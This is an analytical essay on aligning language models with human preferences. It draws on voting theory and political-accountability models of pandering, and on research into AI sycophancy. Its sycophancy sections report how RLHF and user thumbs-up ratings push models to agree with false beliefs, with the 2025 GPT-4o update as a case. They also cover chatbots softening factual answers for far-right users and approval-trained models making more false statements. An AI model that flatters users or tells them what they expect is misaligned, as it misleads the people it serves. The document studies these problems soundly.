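Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) argue in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that Nash learning can also preserve minority views. They prove that it mixes several answers when there is no Condorcet winner, and that such a winner becomes unlikely as the number of answers grows. But the second proof assumes that people rank answers largely at random. When preferences are single-peaked along a line, the median answer is a Condorcet winner, so Nash learning gives it to everyone. Each of the seven people would get an answer with no sentences about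 risk.

Its guarantee also covers only the worst case. Given the four ways to divide $100, a maximal lottery would choose the starting point, the first proposal and the second proposal each a third of the time. This wastes about $32 on average, while the Borda count wastes nothing.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each group's favorite answer a share of the output that reflects the group's size. Comparisons set an upper limit on how many people like an answer best, though they don't directly reveal the number. If only 43% prefer an answer to some rival, no more than 43% can have it as their favorite. The method finds the lowest such limit for each answer, then makes the answer's probability proportional to it.

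| Method | What the seven people get | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 10 sentences | Ranks answers by average win rate, under ideal conditions |
| Nash learning | 0 sentences | No other mix of answers wins on average |
| Proportional | 0 sentences four times in seven, 10 three times in seven | Every group's favorite gets at least some fraction of its share |

The guarantee is exact in this example but can be weak when there are many answers. It also conflicts with always choosing the Condorcet winner, so developers must decide how much of each to give up. Kim and colleagues measured this trade-off with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 movies. RLHF's choices beat a randomly chosen movie 78% of the time, but at least one group's favorite never appeared. In the most proportional version of their method, every group's favorite got at least 49% of that group's share, and the win rate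 fell to 60%.

A proportional mix also doesn't match answers to people. Someone who wants ten sentences gets none four times in seven. The expected total squared loss for the seven people is 343, which is worse than giving everyone none. A proportional mix makes more sense for opinions, where users may benefit from seeing a range, than for a setting the AI could ask each user about.

Developers could also collect more than one comparison from each person. With only one, they can't distinguish a population that doesn't care from one that is split between strong opposing views. Halpern and colleagues report that two are enough, under some assumptions about how preferences are structured. A developer could then choose a rule that takes strength of feeling into account.

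None of these methods corrects a mistake that all the raters share, because a voting rule uses only their comparisons. Borda, maximal lotteries and the proportional method are all Pareto efficient, a property that researchers normally want from a voting rule. Here it means that if every rater prefers one answer to another, the method favors that answer too, so a shared mistake is certain to survive.

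If a tenth of the raters know better, a proportional model might give the right answer about a tenth of the time, but users couldn't tell which answers were right. Distortion also misses this problem. It defines utility as whatever people's choices reflect, so it would count the wrong answer as a success.

### When people choose among models

In the cases so far, everyone has shared one AI. In a market, people choose which model to use, and each model may learn mainly from its own users. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, September 2026) investigates whether this could push models apart politically, using an earlier experiment on people, new training experiments on models and a computer simulation.

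In the earlier experiment, 1,884 Americans judged answers from four AI systems and later chose one to use, knowing they would be paid for accurate answers. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. In 71% of cases, people chose a model they had previously preferred.

For the training experiments, Törnberg and colleagues made pairs of identical copies of three open models. They trained one copy in each pair on feedback from a 90% Democratic audience and the other on feedback from a 90% Republican one. The raters were synthetic, and each preferred the available answer most popular with their party in Pew Research Center surveys. The team then asked both copies 160 new questions on which the parties differ widely.

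| Model | Questions on which the two copies chose different answers |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1% |

Some of this difference may be chance, because the researchers didn't train pairs of copies on identical feedback for comparison. But in all 15 runs, the copy with mostly Democratic raters gave answers relatively more popular with Democrats, on average. Qwen's copies also diverged on whole subjects that the researchers left out of training, while the other two models' copies did so less consistently.

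These figures come from training under strong pressure, and real effects could be much smaller. With gentler training, the copies of Qwen and Mistral disagreed on only 3% to 4% of questions. In a test on a smaller Qwen model, run once per setting, training both copies on feedback from the whole population instead of separate audiences also cut disagreement, from 31.9% to 3.8%.

The evidence that the process reinforces itself comes only from the simulation. It has 5,000 artificial users and four models that start close together on a left–right line. Users tend to choose models near their own views, and each model moves toward the average feedback of its users while a penalty pulls it back toward a shared starting point. Small initial differences grew, and the models almost always kept their original order. When the researchers shuffled the feedback so that models no longer learned from their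 own users, most of the divergence disappeared.

Divergence grew only when users cared enough about political fit and models responded strongly enough to feedback. The results of the experiment on people fit values above or below that threshold. The experiment also compared existing AI systems, so nobody has yet shown that users would notice the differences that training produced and choose between systems based on them.

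Hotelling's shops and Downs's parties move toward each other because that is how they win the people in between. A model that learns only from its current users gets no ratings from people who went elsewhere, so its training doesn't move it toward them in the same way. The resulting variety may be good for people on matters of taste, but on matters of fact each model would learn the mistakes its own audience shares. Pooling ratings across companies would keep the models from growing as far apart, but Törnberg and colleagues doubt that companies would do this voluntarily, since they want to protect their data and please their existing users.

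## When does a well-informed agent do what people believe is best instead of what it knows is best?

No method of counting votes can correct a mistake that all voters share, but an official who knows better could. Maskin and Tirole used their model of elected and unelected officials to work out when an official who wants another term will pander to voters instead, and when voters would be better off without elections.

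### Two decisions and four numbers

In the model, somebody chooses between two actions in each of two periods. Each time, one action is right for voters and the other is wrong. Voters get one point for a right action and nothing for a wrong one, so the best possible total is 2.

Officials always know which action is right, but voters know only which action is more likely to be right, and that action is the popular one. The outcome depends on four numbers.

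| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the popular action is right | 0.7 |
| π | Chance that an official is congruent | 0.8 |
| δ | Value of staying in office, relative to choosing the preferred action now | Varies |
| q | Chance that voters learn whether the first action was right before they vote | Varies |

A congruent official prefers the right action. A noncongruent official prefers the wrong one, perhaps because it helps an interest group. Both kinds also like being in office. Suppose that choosing their preferred action is worth G to an official, holding office is worth R, and they multiply anything in the second period by β because it is further away. Then

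δ = β(G + R) / G.

If G is 1, R is 1.5 and β is 0.8, then δ is 2, so another term is worth twice as much to the official as getting their way now.

No election follows the second period, so every official does what they prefer in that period. An election can therefore help voters only by changing what officials do in the first period or who holds office in the second.

### Voters, judges and politicians

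Suppose first that voters never learn in time whether the first action was right, so q is 0. If they make both decisions themselves, they choose the popular action each time and get 2p. If they give both decisions to an official they can't remove, whom Maskin and Tirole call a judge, the official's own preferred action is taken each time. That action is right whenever the official is congruent, so voters get 2π.

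With an elected official, the result depends on δ. If δ is above 1, the official chooses the popular action whatever they know or want, because another term is worth more to them than taking the action they prefer. Voters get p in the first period. Because anyone in office would have done the same, voters learn nothing about the official and can expect only π in the second period, for a total of p + π.

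If δ is below 1, officials do what they prefer even though they may lose their jobs for it. In the example, 80 of 100 officials are congruent, and 56 of them choose the popular action while 24 choose the unpopular one. Of the 20 noncongruent officials, 14 choose the unpopular action because the popular one is right, and 6 choose the popular action because it is wrong. So 56 of the 62 officials who chose the popular action are congruent, or 90%, compared with 24 of the 38 who chose the unpopular one, or 63%. A new official has an 80% chance of being congruent, so voters keep the 62 and replace the 38.

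This is crude, because voters throw out 24 officials who were right. But about 30 of the 38 replacements are congruent, which brings the number of congruent officials in the second period to about 86. In general, the total for voters is

π[1 + π + 2p(1 − π)].

| Who decides | Formula | Total when p = 0.7 and π = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Voters directly | 2p | 1.4 |
| An official whom voters can't remove | 2π | 1.6 |
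| An elected official, δ above 1 | p + π | 1.5 |
| An elected official, δ below 1 | π[1 + π + 2p(1 − π)] | 1.664 |

Electing an official who always panders gives voters their own judgment in the first period and an official they haven't screened in the second. The value of this arrangement is p + π, halfway between 2p for letting voters decide for themselves and 2π for appointing an official and leaving that official alone, so it is never better than both. Voters should decide for themselves if they are more likely to be right than officials are to be congruent, and otherwise they should appoint an official.

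Elections are worth having if officials value staying in office less than taking the action they prefer now (δ < 1). Direct votes are better still when the public is well informed. If an official has an 80% chance of sharing the public's interests (π = 0.8), direct votes do better once the action the public favors has more than about an 86% chance of being the right one (p > 0.86).

An official may pander on one issue but not on another. If a decision about going to war matters three times as much to them as an ordinary decision, δ for that decision falls from 2 to 0.67 and they do what they think is best. A model trained only on approval has nothing that corresponds to G, so its δ is effectively infinite. Training that rewards correct answers gives it something like G.

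### What changes when voters find out

Now suppose voters sometimes learn whether the first action was right. If they do, they reelect an official who was right and replace one who was wrong.

Take a congruent official who knows that the popular action is wrong. Suppose that voters who learn nothing reelect anyone who made the popular choice and replace anyone who didn't. An official who panders keeps their job only if voters don't find out, which is worth δ(1 − q). An official who does the right thing gets 1 immediately and keeps their job if voters do find out, which is worth 1 + δq in total. Pandering is therefore better for the official only if

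δ(1 − 2q) > 1.

When δ is 2, this requires q to be below 0.25. Above that level, full pandering can't last.

Getting noncongruent officials to behave well takes more feedback. They give up a payoff of 1 by choosing the right action. If voters who learn nothing treat the two actions alike, the right action raises the official's chance of reelection by q, which is worth δq to the official. Noncongruent officials will therefore choose the right action if δq is above 1, or q is above 0.5 when δ is 2. The first decision is then always right, and the expected total over both periods is 1 + π, or 1.8. The election no longer reveals who is congruent, because all officials choose the right action in the first period.

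When δq is below 1, there is an outcome that Maskin and Tirole call partial pandering. All 80 congruent officials do the right thing. In the six cases where noncongruent officials want a popular action that is wrong, they choose it. In the 14 cases where the popular action is right but they would rather do something else, eight choose it anyway. Those eight choices serve voters better, so they aren't pandering in the sense used so far, and they raise the number of right decisions in the first period from 80 to 88.

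The number is eight because voters then learn nothing from the choice alone about whether an official is congruent. Of the 30 officials who choose the unpopular action, 24 are congruent, as are 56 of the 70 who choose the popular one. Both shares are 80%, so voters without feedback have no reason to prefer either group. Voters with feedback can remove the 12 officials who were wrong. If q is 0.4, the total for both periods is about 1.72.

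| q, when δ = 2 | What officials do in the first period | Total for voters |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | Everyone panders, or only noncongruent officials sometimes give in | 1.5, or about 1.68 to 1.70 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | Noncongruent officials sometimes give in | About 1.70 to 1.73 |
| Above 0.5 | Everyone does the right thing | 1.8 |

When feedback is rare, two outcomes are possible, depending on what officials and voters expect of each other. A stronger desire for office can make the outcome less certain. If δ is 5 and q is 0.3, officials could all pander if uninformed voters assume that the popular choice was right, or all do the right thing if those voters are more evenhanded.

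The earlier example of 100 questions, in which the popular answer is right 70 times, has a similar threshold. Suppose people approve of the popular answer unless they learn that it is wrong, and of the unpopular one only if they learn that it is right. If they find out with probability q, the pandering AI gets approval 70 + 30(1 − q) times on average and the truthful AI 70 + 30q times, so the truthful AI gets more approval only if q is above one half. At q = 0.3, the pandering AI gets approval 91 times and the truthful AI 79 times. But if people rated only the answers they had been able to check, the truthful AI would get more approval at any q above zero, and at q = 0.3 it would get approval 30 times to the pandering AI's 21.

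Maskin and Tirole's best case depends partly on the model ending after two periods. They note that if generations of officials overlapped, noncongruent officials would sometimes choose the wrong action even when δq is above 1. The result would be close to partial pandering, which is still better than no feedback.

Candidates' promises could also inform voters. Suppose 100 candidates know which action will be right in the second period, and each makes a binding promise to do what they prefer. About 80 will promise the right action, so voters can identify it by counting promises. This fails if candidates will promise anything to get elected, because they will all promise the popular action and then have to carry it out. Comparing the answers of several AI systems has the same weakness if training on approval has pushed them all toward the popular answer.

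### Learning what people think instead of what is true

So far officials have known the right action without any effort. Maskin and Tirole also consider officials who must do research to learn it. Suppose G is 1 and the effort of research lowers a congruent official's payoff by 0.2. Without research, the official's best guess is the popular action, which is right 70% of the time. Research raises a judge's chance of being right to 100%. That adds 0.3 to the judge's expected payoff, which is more than the 0.2 lost to effort, so the research is worth doing.

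For an elected official, research matters only in the 30% of cases where the popular action turns out to be wrong, and acting on the findings loses them the election. If another term is worth 0.8 to them, in those cases they gain 1 from doing the right thing and lose 0.8 from leaving office. The research is therefore worth only 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 to them, and they don't do it. This official would have done the right thing if they had already known what it was. They aren't pandering, because they never learn that the popular action is wrong, but voters get the same action as if they were.

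Officials who want to keep their jobs have a reason to pay for opinion polls if they are unsure what the public believes, but a judge does not. Elections therefore encourage officials to find out what people think and discourage them from finding out what is right. Maskin and Tirole admit that their analysis may overstate the case against elections, because they assume that once an official has considered a question, public opinion doesn't help the official find the right answer. Even so, training on approval similarly rewards a model for working out what a user believes whenever that is easier than working out what is true.

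### Officials who want to look competent

The political scientists Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts showed in 2001 that officials can pander even when they all want what voters want. In their model, some officials are better than others at judging which policy will work, and voters try to keep the competent ones. Devdariani and Hirsch restate and extend this model in *Voter Attention and Electoral Accountability* (2022).

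Suppose there are 100 competent officials, who always know the right policy, and 100 less competent ones, whose information is right 80% of the time. The popular policy is again right 70% of the time. If every official follows their own information, voters see the following.

| | Choose the popular policy | Choose the unpopular policy |
|---|---|---|
| Competent | 70 | 30 |
| Less competent | 62 | 38 |
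| Share who are competent | 53% | 44% |

Competent officials are right more often, and the popular policy is usually right, so making the popular choice is a sign of competence. If a challenger has an even chance of being competent, voters will keep officials who made the popular choice and replace the rest. This is the best use voters can make of what they know.

When a less competent official's information favors the unpopular policy, that information is right in 24 of 38 cases, or 63%. Choosing the popular policy instead lowers the chance of being right to 37% but makes reelection certain, so an official who values another term enough will choose it. Competent officials never pander in this model, because they know for certain which policy is right and care enough about policy that they would not accept a certain failure now in exchange for any future success.

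Pandering is also self-limiting, because if less competent officials always made the popular choice, an unpopular choice would prove that an official was competent, and everyone would want to make one. In an even race where voters get no feedback, less competent officials pander in about eight of the 38 cases. Both groups then choose the unpopular policy 30 times in 100, so voters can't tell from the choice who is competent.

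Pandering does little harm in this example. Each of the eight switches lowers the chance of a right decision by about 26 percentage points, which adds up to roughly two extra mistakes per 100 less competent officials. In Maskin and Tirole's model, full pandering makes congruent officials wrong 30 times in 100 when they could have been right every time. The harm is smaller here because the officials who pander know only slightly more than the public, so ignoring their information leads to few extra mistakes.

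Even an AI that wanted only what its users want would have a reason to agree with them if it were unsure of its answer and needed to seem reliable.

### The uneven burden of proof

Shotts and Scott Ashworth later described how voters in such models reelect an official who made a popular choice unless it proves wrong, but reelect one who made an unpopular choice only if it proves right (Snyder 2011).

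The effect of this depends on how sure the official is. Let c be the official's confidence that the popular policy is wrong. An unpopular choice wins reelection only if it is right and voters find out, which has probability qc. A popular choice wins reelection unless it is wrong and voters find out, which has probability 1 − qc. The unpopular choice is the better way to win votes only if

qc > 1/2.

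An official who is certain that the unpopular choice is right will lose votes by making it unless voters find out the result more than half the time. One who is 63% confident, like the less competent official in the example, needs them to find out 79% of the time. Officials who care about policy will sometimes make the unpopular choice even when voters find out less often than this, but they will lose votes.

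Snyder's example is Earl Warren, who faced a difficult race for reelection as governor of California in 1950. His opponent had made Communist infiltration an issue, and polls showed that a frightened public favored action. Warren proposed a law requiring all state employees to swear that they weren't Communists. Seven months earlier, he had denounced a similar oath for University of California faculty. According to Shotts, Warren's later writings show that he knew the law violated the spirit of the First Amendment and probably wouldn't work.

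An incumbent who is well ahead of the challenger can make the unpopular choice and still stay in office. In the example, 53% of officials who made the popular choice are competent, compared with 44% of those who made the unpopular one. If the challenger has only a 40% chance of being competent, voters will keep the incumbent after either choice unless they learn that it failed.

If the challenger has a 54% chance of being competent, even choosing the popular policy won't save the incumbent. But a visible success would, because 56% of officials whose policy voters have seen succeed are competent. The incumbent's best hope is then the policy most likely to work, whether or not people like it. An unpopular choice can therefore win votes, and pandering should be most common among officials who are neither well ahead of their challengers nor well behind them.

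### Bad decisions that look bold

Officials can also go wrong in the opposite direction. Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts use the term "fake leadership" for choosing an unpopular policy that the official believes is wrong, in order to look competent. This can happen when voters learn the results of unpopular policies but not of popular ones. A popular policy doesn't help an incumbent who is losing, because voters won't see it succeed. If the official's information is wrong, the unpopular policy might succeed where voters can see it.

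Gambling on the unpopular policy makes sense only for officials who know very little. If the popular policy is right 70% of the time and the official's information is right 80% of the time, an official whose information favors the popular policy is 90% sure of it, so the gamble has a 90% chance of failing. If those figures are instead 52% and 55%, the official is only 57% sure. If another term is worth half as much as a right decision now, following the information is then worth 0.57, while gambling is worth 0.43 × 1.5, or about 0.65.

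Officials can also try to look competent by acting when they have no good policy. In *Dynamic Policy Development and Implementation*, Gibbs and Shaver (2026) consider a term in office with two periods, in which competent officials may develop a well-designed policy in either period and incompetent ones never do. A well-designed policy may visibly succeed before the election or take longer, so voters can't tell a bad policy from a good one that hasn't worked yet.

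Suppose there are 80 competent officials and 80 incompetent ones. A competent official has a 50% chance of developing a good policy in each period, and a good policy has a 50% chance of succeeding in each period after it starts. Of the competent officials, 40 act early, 20 act late and 20 never act. Those with no results by the election are ten who acted early, ten who acted late and the 20 who never acted. Incompetent officials who gain only reputation from a policy will copy this group in the same proportions, so 20 act early, 20 act late and 40 do nothing. Two-thirds of all early policies are therefore well designed, but only half of the late ones are.

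By the same logic, an AI might win more approval by guessing confidently than by admitting it doesn't know, if users can't tell a guess from knowledge.

### When voters choose what to check

In the models above, voters don't choose whether they learn the result of a policy. Devdariani and Hirsch let voters decide whether to find out after they have seen which policy the official chose. Finding out takes time and effort, so it is worthwhile only if it might change how they vote. What voters look for therefore depends on how they already plan to vote.

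Voters who plan to keep the incumbent are looking for a failure. In the example with 200 officials, 14 of the 68 unpopular choices fail (21%), but only six of the 132 popular ones do (5%). These voters therefore check unpopular policies first, so choosing a popular policy helps the incumbent avoid being checked. Voters who plan to replace the incumbent are looking for a success, which is more likely after a popular choice, so a struggling incumbent who wants attention can get it by choosing the popular policy.

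In both cases the popular policy is better for the incumbent, so fake leadership never occurs when voters decide what to check. But pandering can now occur in lopsided races too. An incumbent with a comfortable lead, who could have chosen an unpopular policy and still won, now has a reason to avoid it because it would invite scrutiny.

Voters do the most checking of whether an official's choice was right in close races, when they are least sure how to vote. They also tend to check unpopular choices more than popular ones, even though panderers make the popular ones. A panderer may be right by accident, while a competent official who does something unpopular is always right, so voters are more likely to find a good official than to expose a bad one. This can encourage honesty, because an official who was right to do something unpopular is more likely to get credit for it.

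Whether voters benefit from being able to check policies depends on how hard checking is. When it is easy, they check everything and officials follow their own information. When it is very hard, they check nothing and the earlier results apply. In between, they check some policies more than others, which can increase pandering enough to leave voters worse off than if they couldn't check at all. This happens only when less competent officials have poor information.

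All of this assumes that one voter represents the whole electorate. Devdariani and Hirsch acknowledge that this is a stronger assumption than usual, because real voters have as little reason to become informed as Downs thought. People who use an AI for their own decisions have more reason to check its answers, but if they check only the ones that surprise them, an AI that needs their approval takes less risk by telling them what they expect to hear.

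Voters may also judge a government by how well off they feel, which depends partly on luck. In late 2014 Georgia's currency began to fall sharply against the dollar. Many Georgians had borrowed in dollars, and the ruling party lost support even though the government could do little about the exchange rate. *Agency Problems in Political Science* (Devdariani, 2022) uses this case to introduce a model in which officials can foresee an outside shock and voters can't separate its effects from those of policy.

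Very large shocks decide the election whatever the official does, so the official has no reason to pander by choosing a popular policy over the one most likely to work. If the shock is small, voters can still judge the policy by its results, so the policy most likely to work is also the best way to be reelected. Officials pander only when they expect a medium shock, and only if less competent officials are poorly informed. Before a medium bad shock, even a successful unpopular policy probably won't save the official, so the official gambles that the popular policy will succeed. Before a medium good shock, the official chooses the popular policy because voters may forgive it if it fails. Overall, voters are worse off when officials can see shocks coming.

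### Do presidents pander?

In 2004, Canes-Wrone and Shotts tested some of these ideas by comparing American presidents' positions on 235 budget issues from 1972 to 1999 with polls on what the public wanted. Newswise reports that presidents and the public agreed only 51% of the time, far less than if presidents always did what was popular. Agreement was above 90% on health, crime and Social Security, but only 32% on defense spending and foreign aid.

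The effect of a president's approval rating depended on the next election.

| Next election | President's approval rating | As approval rises, a popular position becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Distant | Any | Neither more nor less likely |
| Soon | Below 50% | More likely |
| Soon | 60% or higher | Less likely |

Presidents with average ratings followed public opinion most closely as an election approached, while very popular and very unpopular presidents were more willing to go against it. The common belief that unpopular presidents are the most likely to pander appears to be wrong. The pattern fits the theory well, since a president who is far behind needs a real success and one who is far ahead can withstand some disapproval.

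The differences between issues are harder to interpret. Presidents agreed with the public most on what Shotts and other researchers call "doorstep issues", which people encounter in daily life. Following opinion on these issues may do little harm if the public is usually right about familiar questions. But people may see the results of health or crime policy sooner than those of foreign aid, which should make presidents less inclined to pander on health and crime. High agreement could mean that presidents and the public both had good reasons to want the same thing.

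The study can't show whether presidents pandered, because that depends on what they believed, and the study compares what they proposed with what the public wanted. Suppose a president moves toward public opinion in the months before an election. The president may know that the public is wrong and give in to win votes. Or the president may have wanted a policy that was worse for the public and dropped it because voters would object, like the eight noncongruent officials in Maskin and Tirole's model. The proposals and polls could look the same in both cases, but elections harm voters in the first and help them in the second.

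Presidents can also shape public opinion, and Canes-Wrone's book *Who Leads Whom?* examines how far they do so as well as how far they follow it, according to Princeton University's *Q&A* (2006). A president who has persuaded the public will agree with it without conceding anything. Persuasion alone doesn't easily explain why the link with approval ratings appears only near elections, so it is more likely that presidents were responding to voters to some extent in those cases. But the 235 issues are not fully independent evidence, because only six presidents held office in those years.

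Going against public opinion is just as ambiguous. Shotts uses "leadership" for doing what is in voters' interest even if they disagree, but a president with a 70% approval rating who ignores the polls may be pursuing a private agenda. To tell which, we would need to know both what the president believed and how the policy turned out. Warren's case is more convincing than the polling data because his writings are evidence of what he knew, although he wrote them after the election. AI researchers have an advantage because they can ask a model the same question with and without a hint of what the user believes.

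## Do AI systems pander to the people who rate them?

Suppose someone asks an AI whether muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising, and adds that they think it does but aren't sure. Muscle does not turn into fat. A language model's replies vary, so before preference training it might correct this person in 80 answers out of 100 and agree with them in the other 20. Whether training on approval makes agreement more common depends on which answers the reward model scores higher.

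### How training amplifies agreement

Shapira and colleagues, who use the muscle question as an example, worked out the effect for an idealized version of RLHF. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by

e^(kr),

where r is the answer's score and k is how hard the training pushes toward high scores. It then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 100%.

Suppose agreeing answers score 1, corrections score 0 and k is 1. The 20 agreeing answers now count for 20 × 2.72, or about 54, while the 80 corrections still count for 80. Agreement rises from 20% to 54/134, or about 40%. The general formula is

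change in agreement = Cov(A, e^(kr)) / mean of e^(kr),

where A is 1 if an answer agrees with the false belief and 0 if it corrects it. The covariance is positive if agreeing answers have larger weights, on average, than corrections do, among the answers the model was already writing. Training increases agreement if the covariance is positive and reduces it if the covariance is negative. In the example, the covariance is 0.275 and the mean weight is 1.344, so agreement rises by about 20 percentage points.

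The size of the effect also depends on where the model starts.

| Agreement before training | After mild training (k = 1) | After strong training (k = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 17% |
| 20% | 40% | 83% |
| 50% | 73% | 95% |

A model that almost always corrects the user gives few agreeing answers for training to reinforce. Shapira and colleagues therefore conclude that training hardly affects a model that is confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user believes. The last column suggests a limit to this, since strong enough training can make even a rare answer common. But the effect is strongest on questions where the model is unsure. In that respect, the model resembles the less competent officials in the last section, who pander because they aren't sure, more than Maskin and Tirole's officials, who always know the right action.

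Average scores can also mislead. Suppose agreeing answers still score 1, but one correction in ten is excellent and scores 3, while the rest score 0. Corrections now average only 0.3. Mild training (k = 0.5) raises agreement from 20% to 23%, but strong training (k = 2) cuts it to 4%, because it shifts output toward the highest-scoring answers, which are all corrections. Strong training can also raise agreement when corrections have the higher average, if a few agreeing answers are unusually appealing.

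### Why raters reward agreement

The scores come from people's comparisons, and only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can teach a reward model to favor agreement. If a share P of raters prefers the agreeing answer in such a pair, the pair contributes

ln(P / (1 − P)),

which is positive when P is above one half. When the usual reward model can fit the comparisons exactly, agreeing answers get higher scores on average if the mean of these numbers is above zero.

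Agreeing answers can win most comparisons with corrections and still have a lower average score. Suppose nine out of ten agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, and the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of all comparisons, but their average score, measured in log-odds, is about 0.09 lower than that of corrections.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known early evidence that people favor agreement. As Shapira and colleagues summarize it, raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after the researchers controlled for truthfulness and other qualities. Raters may share the user's belief and so think the answer is correct, or they may find it more supportive even when they don't share the belief.

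If shared mistakes are an important cause, the bias should be strongest when the person who asked the question also judges the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but don't test it. If they are right, a thumbs-up from a user is a riskier training signal than a rating from a paid stranger.

Researchers tested how often reward models favor agreement. They took factual questions and added a wrong suggestion from the user, or had the user object to the model's first answer and ask whether it was sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate. Public reward models then scored all 128. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score.

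When the researchers drew several answers from a model and kept the one the reward model scored highest, drawing more answers increased sycophancy on prompts where the reward model favored agreement and reduced it on the others. The model was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before.

The 30% to 40% figure is only a rough guide to commercial systems. The three reward models were small, and companies often use larger, private ones. The two sets of answers may also have differed in style, so a reward model that gives higher scores to an encouraging tone could appear to be rewarding agreement. Even if the figure is accurate, the correction received the higher reward on most prompts.

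Shapira and colleagues derive a remedy, which is to subtract a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

(1/k) × ln(m₁ / m₀),

where m₁ and m₀ are the mean weights of agreeing and correcting answers. If this is negative, no penalty is needed. In the first example it equals 1, which exactly cancels the advantage of agreeing. Agreement then stays at 20%, so the penalty leaves alone whatever sycophancy the model had before.

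They prove that this changes the trained model less than any other correction that achieves the same result, but they didn't train a model with it. They do report that Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy in 2024 by subtracting a cruder agreement signal. The harder problem is that the penalty applies only to false beliefs, so someone has to know which beliefs are false. Developers can determine that for trivia, but usually not for a business plan or a quarrel with a spouse.

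### How much of it comes from ratings?

Most sycophancy may not start in approval training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) traced it through the training of three open models whose developers released a copy after each stage. One of the paper's three tests measures how often a model drops a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question after a simulated user disputes it.

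| Model | After next-word training | After learning from example answers | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

All three models were most likely to give in before they were trained as assistants. Preference training made two of them less likely to give in and one slightly more likely. The other two tests measured agreement with users' opinions and excessive protection of users' self-image. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

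On opinions and self-image, most of the increase came earlier, when the models learned from example answers. SmolLM3, for instance, agreed with users' opinions 71% of the time after next-word training and 92% after the examples, and stayed at 92% after preference training. OLMo 3 had a large late increase, from 82% to 94%, but it came in a stage after preference training that rewards answers a program can check.

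These results are consistent with those of Shapira and colleagues. If the reward favors agreement on a third of prompts and correction on the rest, training can make sycophancy much worse on some questions while barely changing the average. Yang and colleagues also studied fairly small models, and a company that gives users' ratings more weight could get a different result.

Raters' approval can also shape a model through its training examples. OpenAI says that people or existing models write the ideal answers it uses for training. If an existing model learned to agree with people because they rewarded it, a new model trained on its answers could copy the habit before anyone rates the new model's own answers. Yang and colleagues stress developers' responsibility, since developers choose the examples. Some of a model's apparent approval-seeking may therefore be imitation, like a new official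 in the election models who copies how a predecessor chased votes.

### What happened with GPT-4o

The GPT‑4o update of April 2025 is the best-documented case of users' approval affecting a widely used product. OpenAI first blamed short-term feedback in general, then gave a more specific explanation on May 2.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and the new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company says user feedback can favor more agreeable answers and likely amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

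The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests and with users. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The expert testers who had doubts about the model didn't mention sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI therefore had to weigh good test results and user feedback against doubts that nobody had measured.

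Two days after the rollout finished, early use and further feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and later restored the previous version.

The case fits the conjecture about people who judge answers to their own questions, because ChatGPT users do this when they give a thumbs-up. But OpenAI changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed to the sycophancy. There is stronger evidence that approval affected which model was released, since OpenAI released this one because users liked it, whatever had made it sycophantic.

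A cleaner test is to train models to win approval and see what else changes. El and Zou did this in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), with models that competed for simulated customers, voters and social media followers. The models won more approval and also made more false or harmful statements. We would expect this from the 100 questions, although simulated audiences may be easier to fool than real ones. Only some of these statements would count as pandering, because a false sales pitch can win people over by changing their beliefs instead of agreeing with them.

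### When a user's politics change the answer

The same reward model can score agreement highly both when a user calls climate change a hoax and when a user calls it a crisis, so raters who reward agreement don't necessarily push a model to the left or the right. Political questions are therefore a good way to test for pandering, since researchers can keep the question the same and vary the user.

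In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) had the AI model DeepSeek-V3.2 play users with five political outlooks, from the far left to the far right, in three tones of voice, and ran each combination 100 times. The simulated users argued with ChatGPT (running GPT‑4o) or xAI's Grok about immigration, elections and vaccines, without naming their ideology.

According to *AI Pandering* (2026), the chatbots moved toward the user's starting view in 60% to 90% of conversations. This is weaker evidence of pandering than it may seem, because many of the views were easy to accept. The far-right user argued that people have a right to question official medical claims, and the mainstream liberal user argued that American elections are overwhelmingly secure. A chatbot could agree with both without contradicting itself. One measure of agreement also relied on the simulated user to end the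 chat with a codeword once it had supposedly won the argument.

The factual questions at the end of each session are better evidence. One was whether many illegal immigrants voted in the 2020 presidential election. ChatGPT explicitly said no to more than 85% of centrist and liberal users, but only to about 60% to 70% of far-right ones. Grok's figures were about 75% for liberals and 65% for the far right. The softer answers typically acknowledged "concerns" or "allegations" before saying that investigations had found no evidence. Most of these answers were still true, so far-right users got a less clear answer more often than a false one.

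Answers to two other questions barely changed. ChatGPT said in almost every conversation that vaccines don't do more harm than good, and both chatbots overwhelmingly attributed global warming to human activity.

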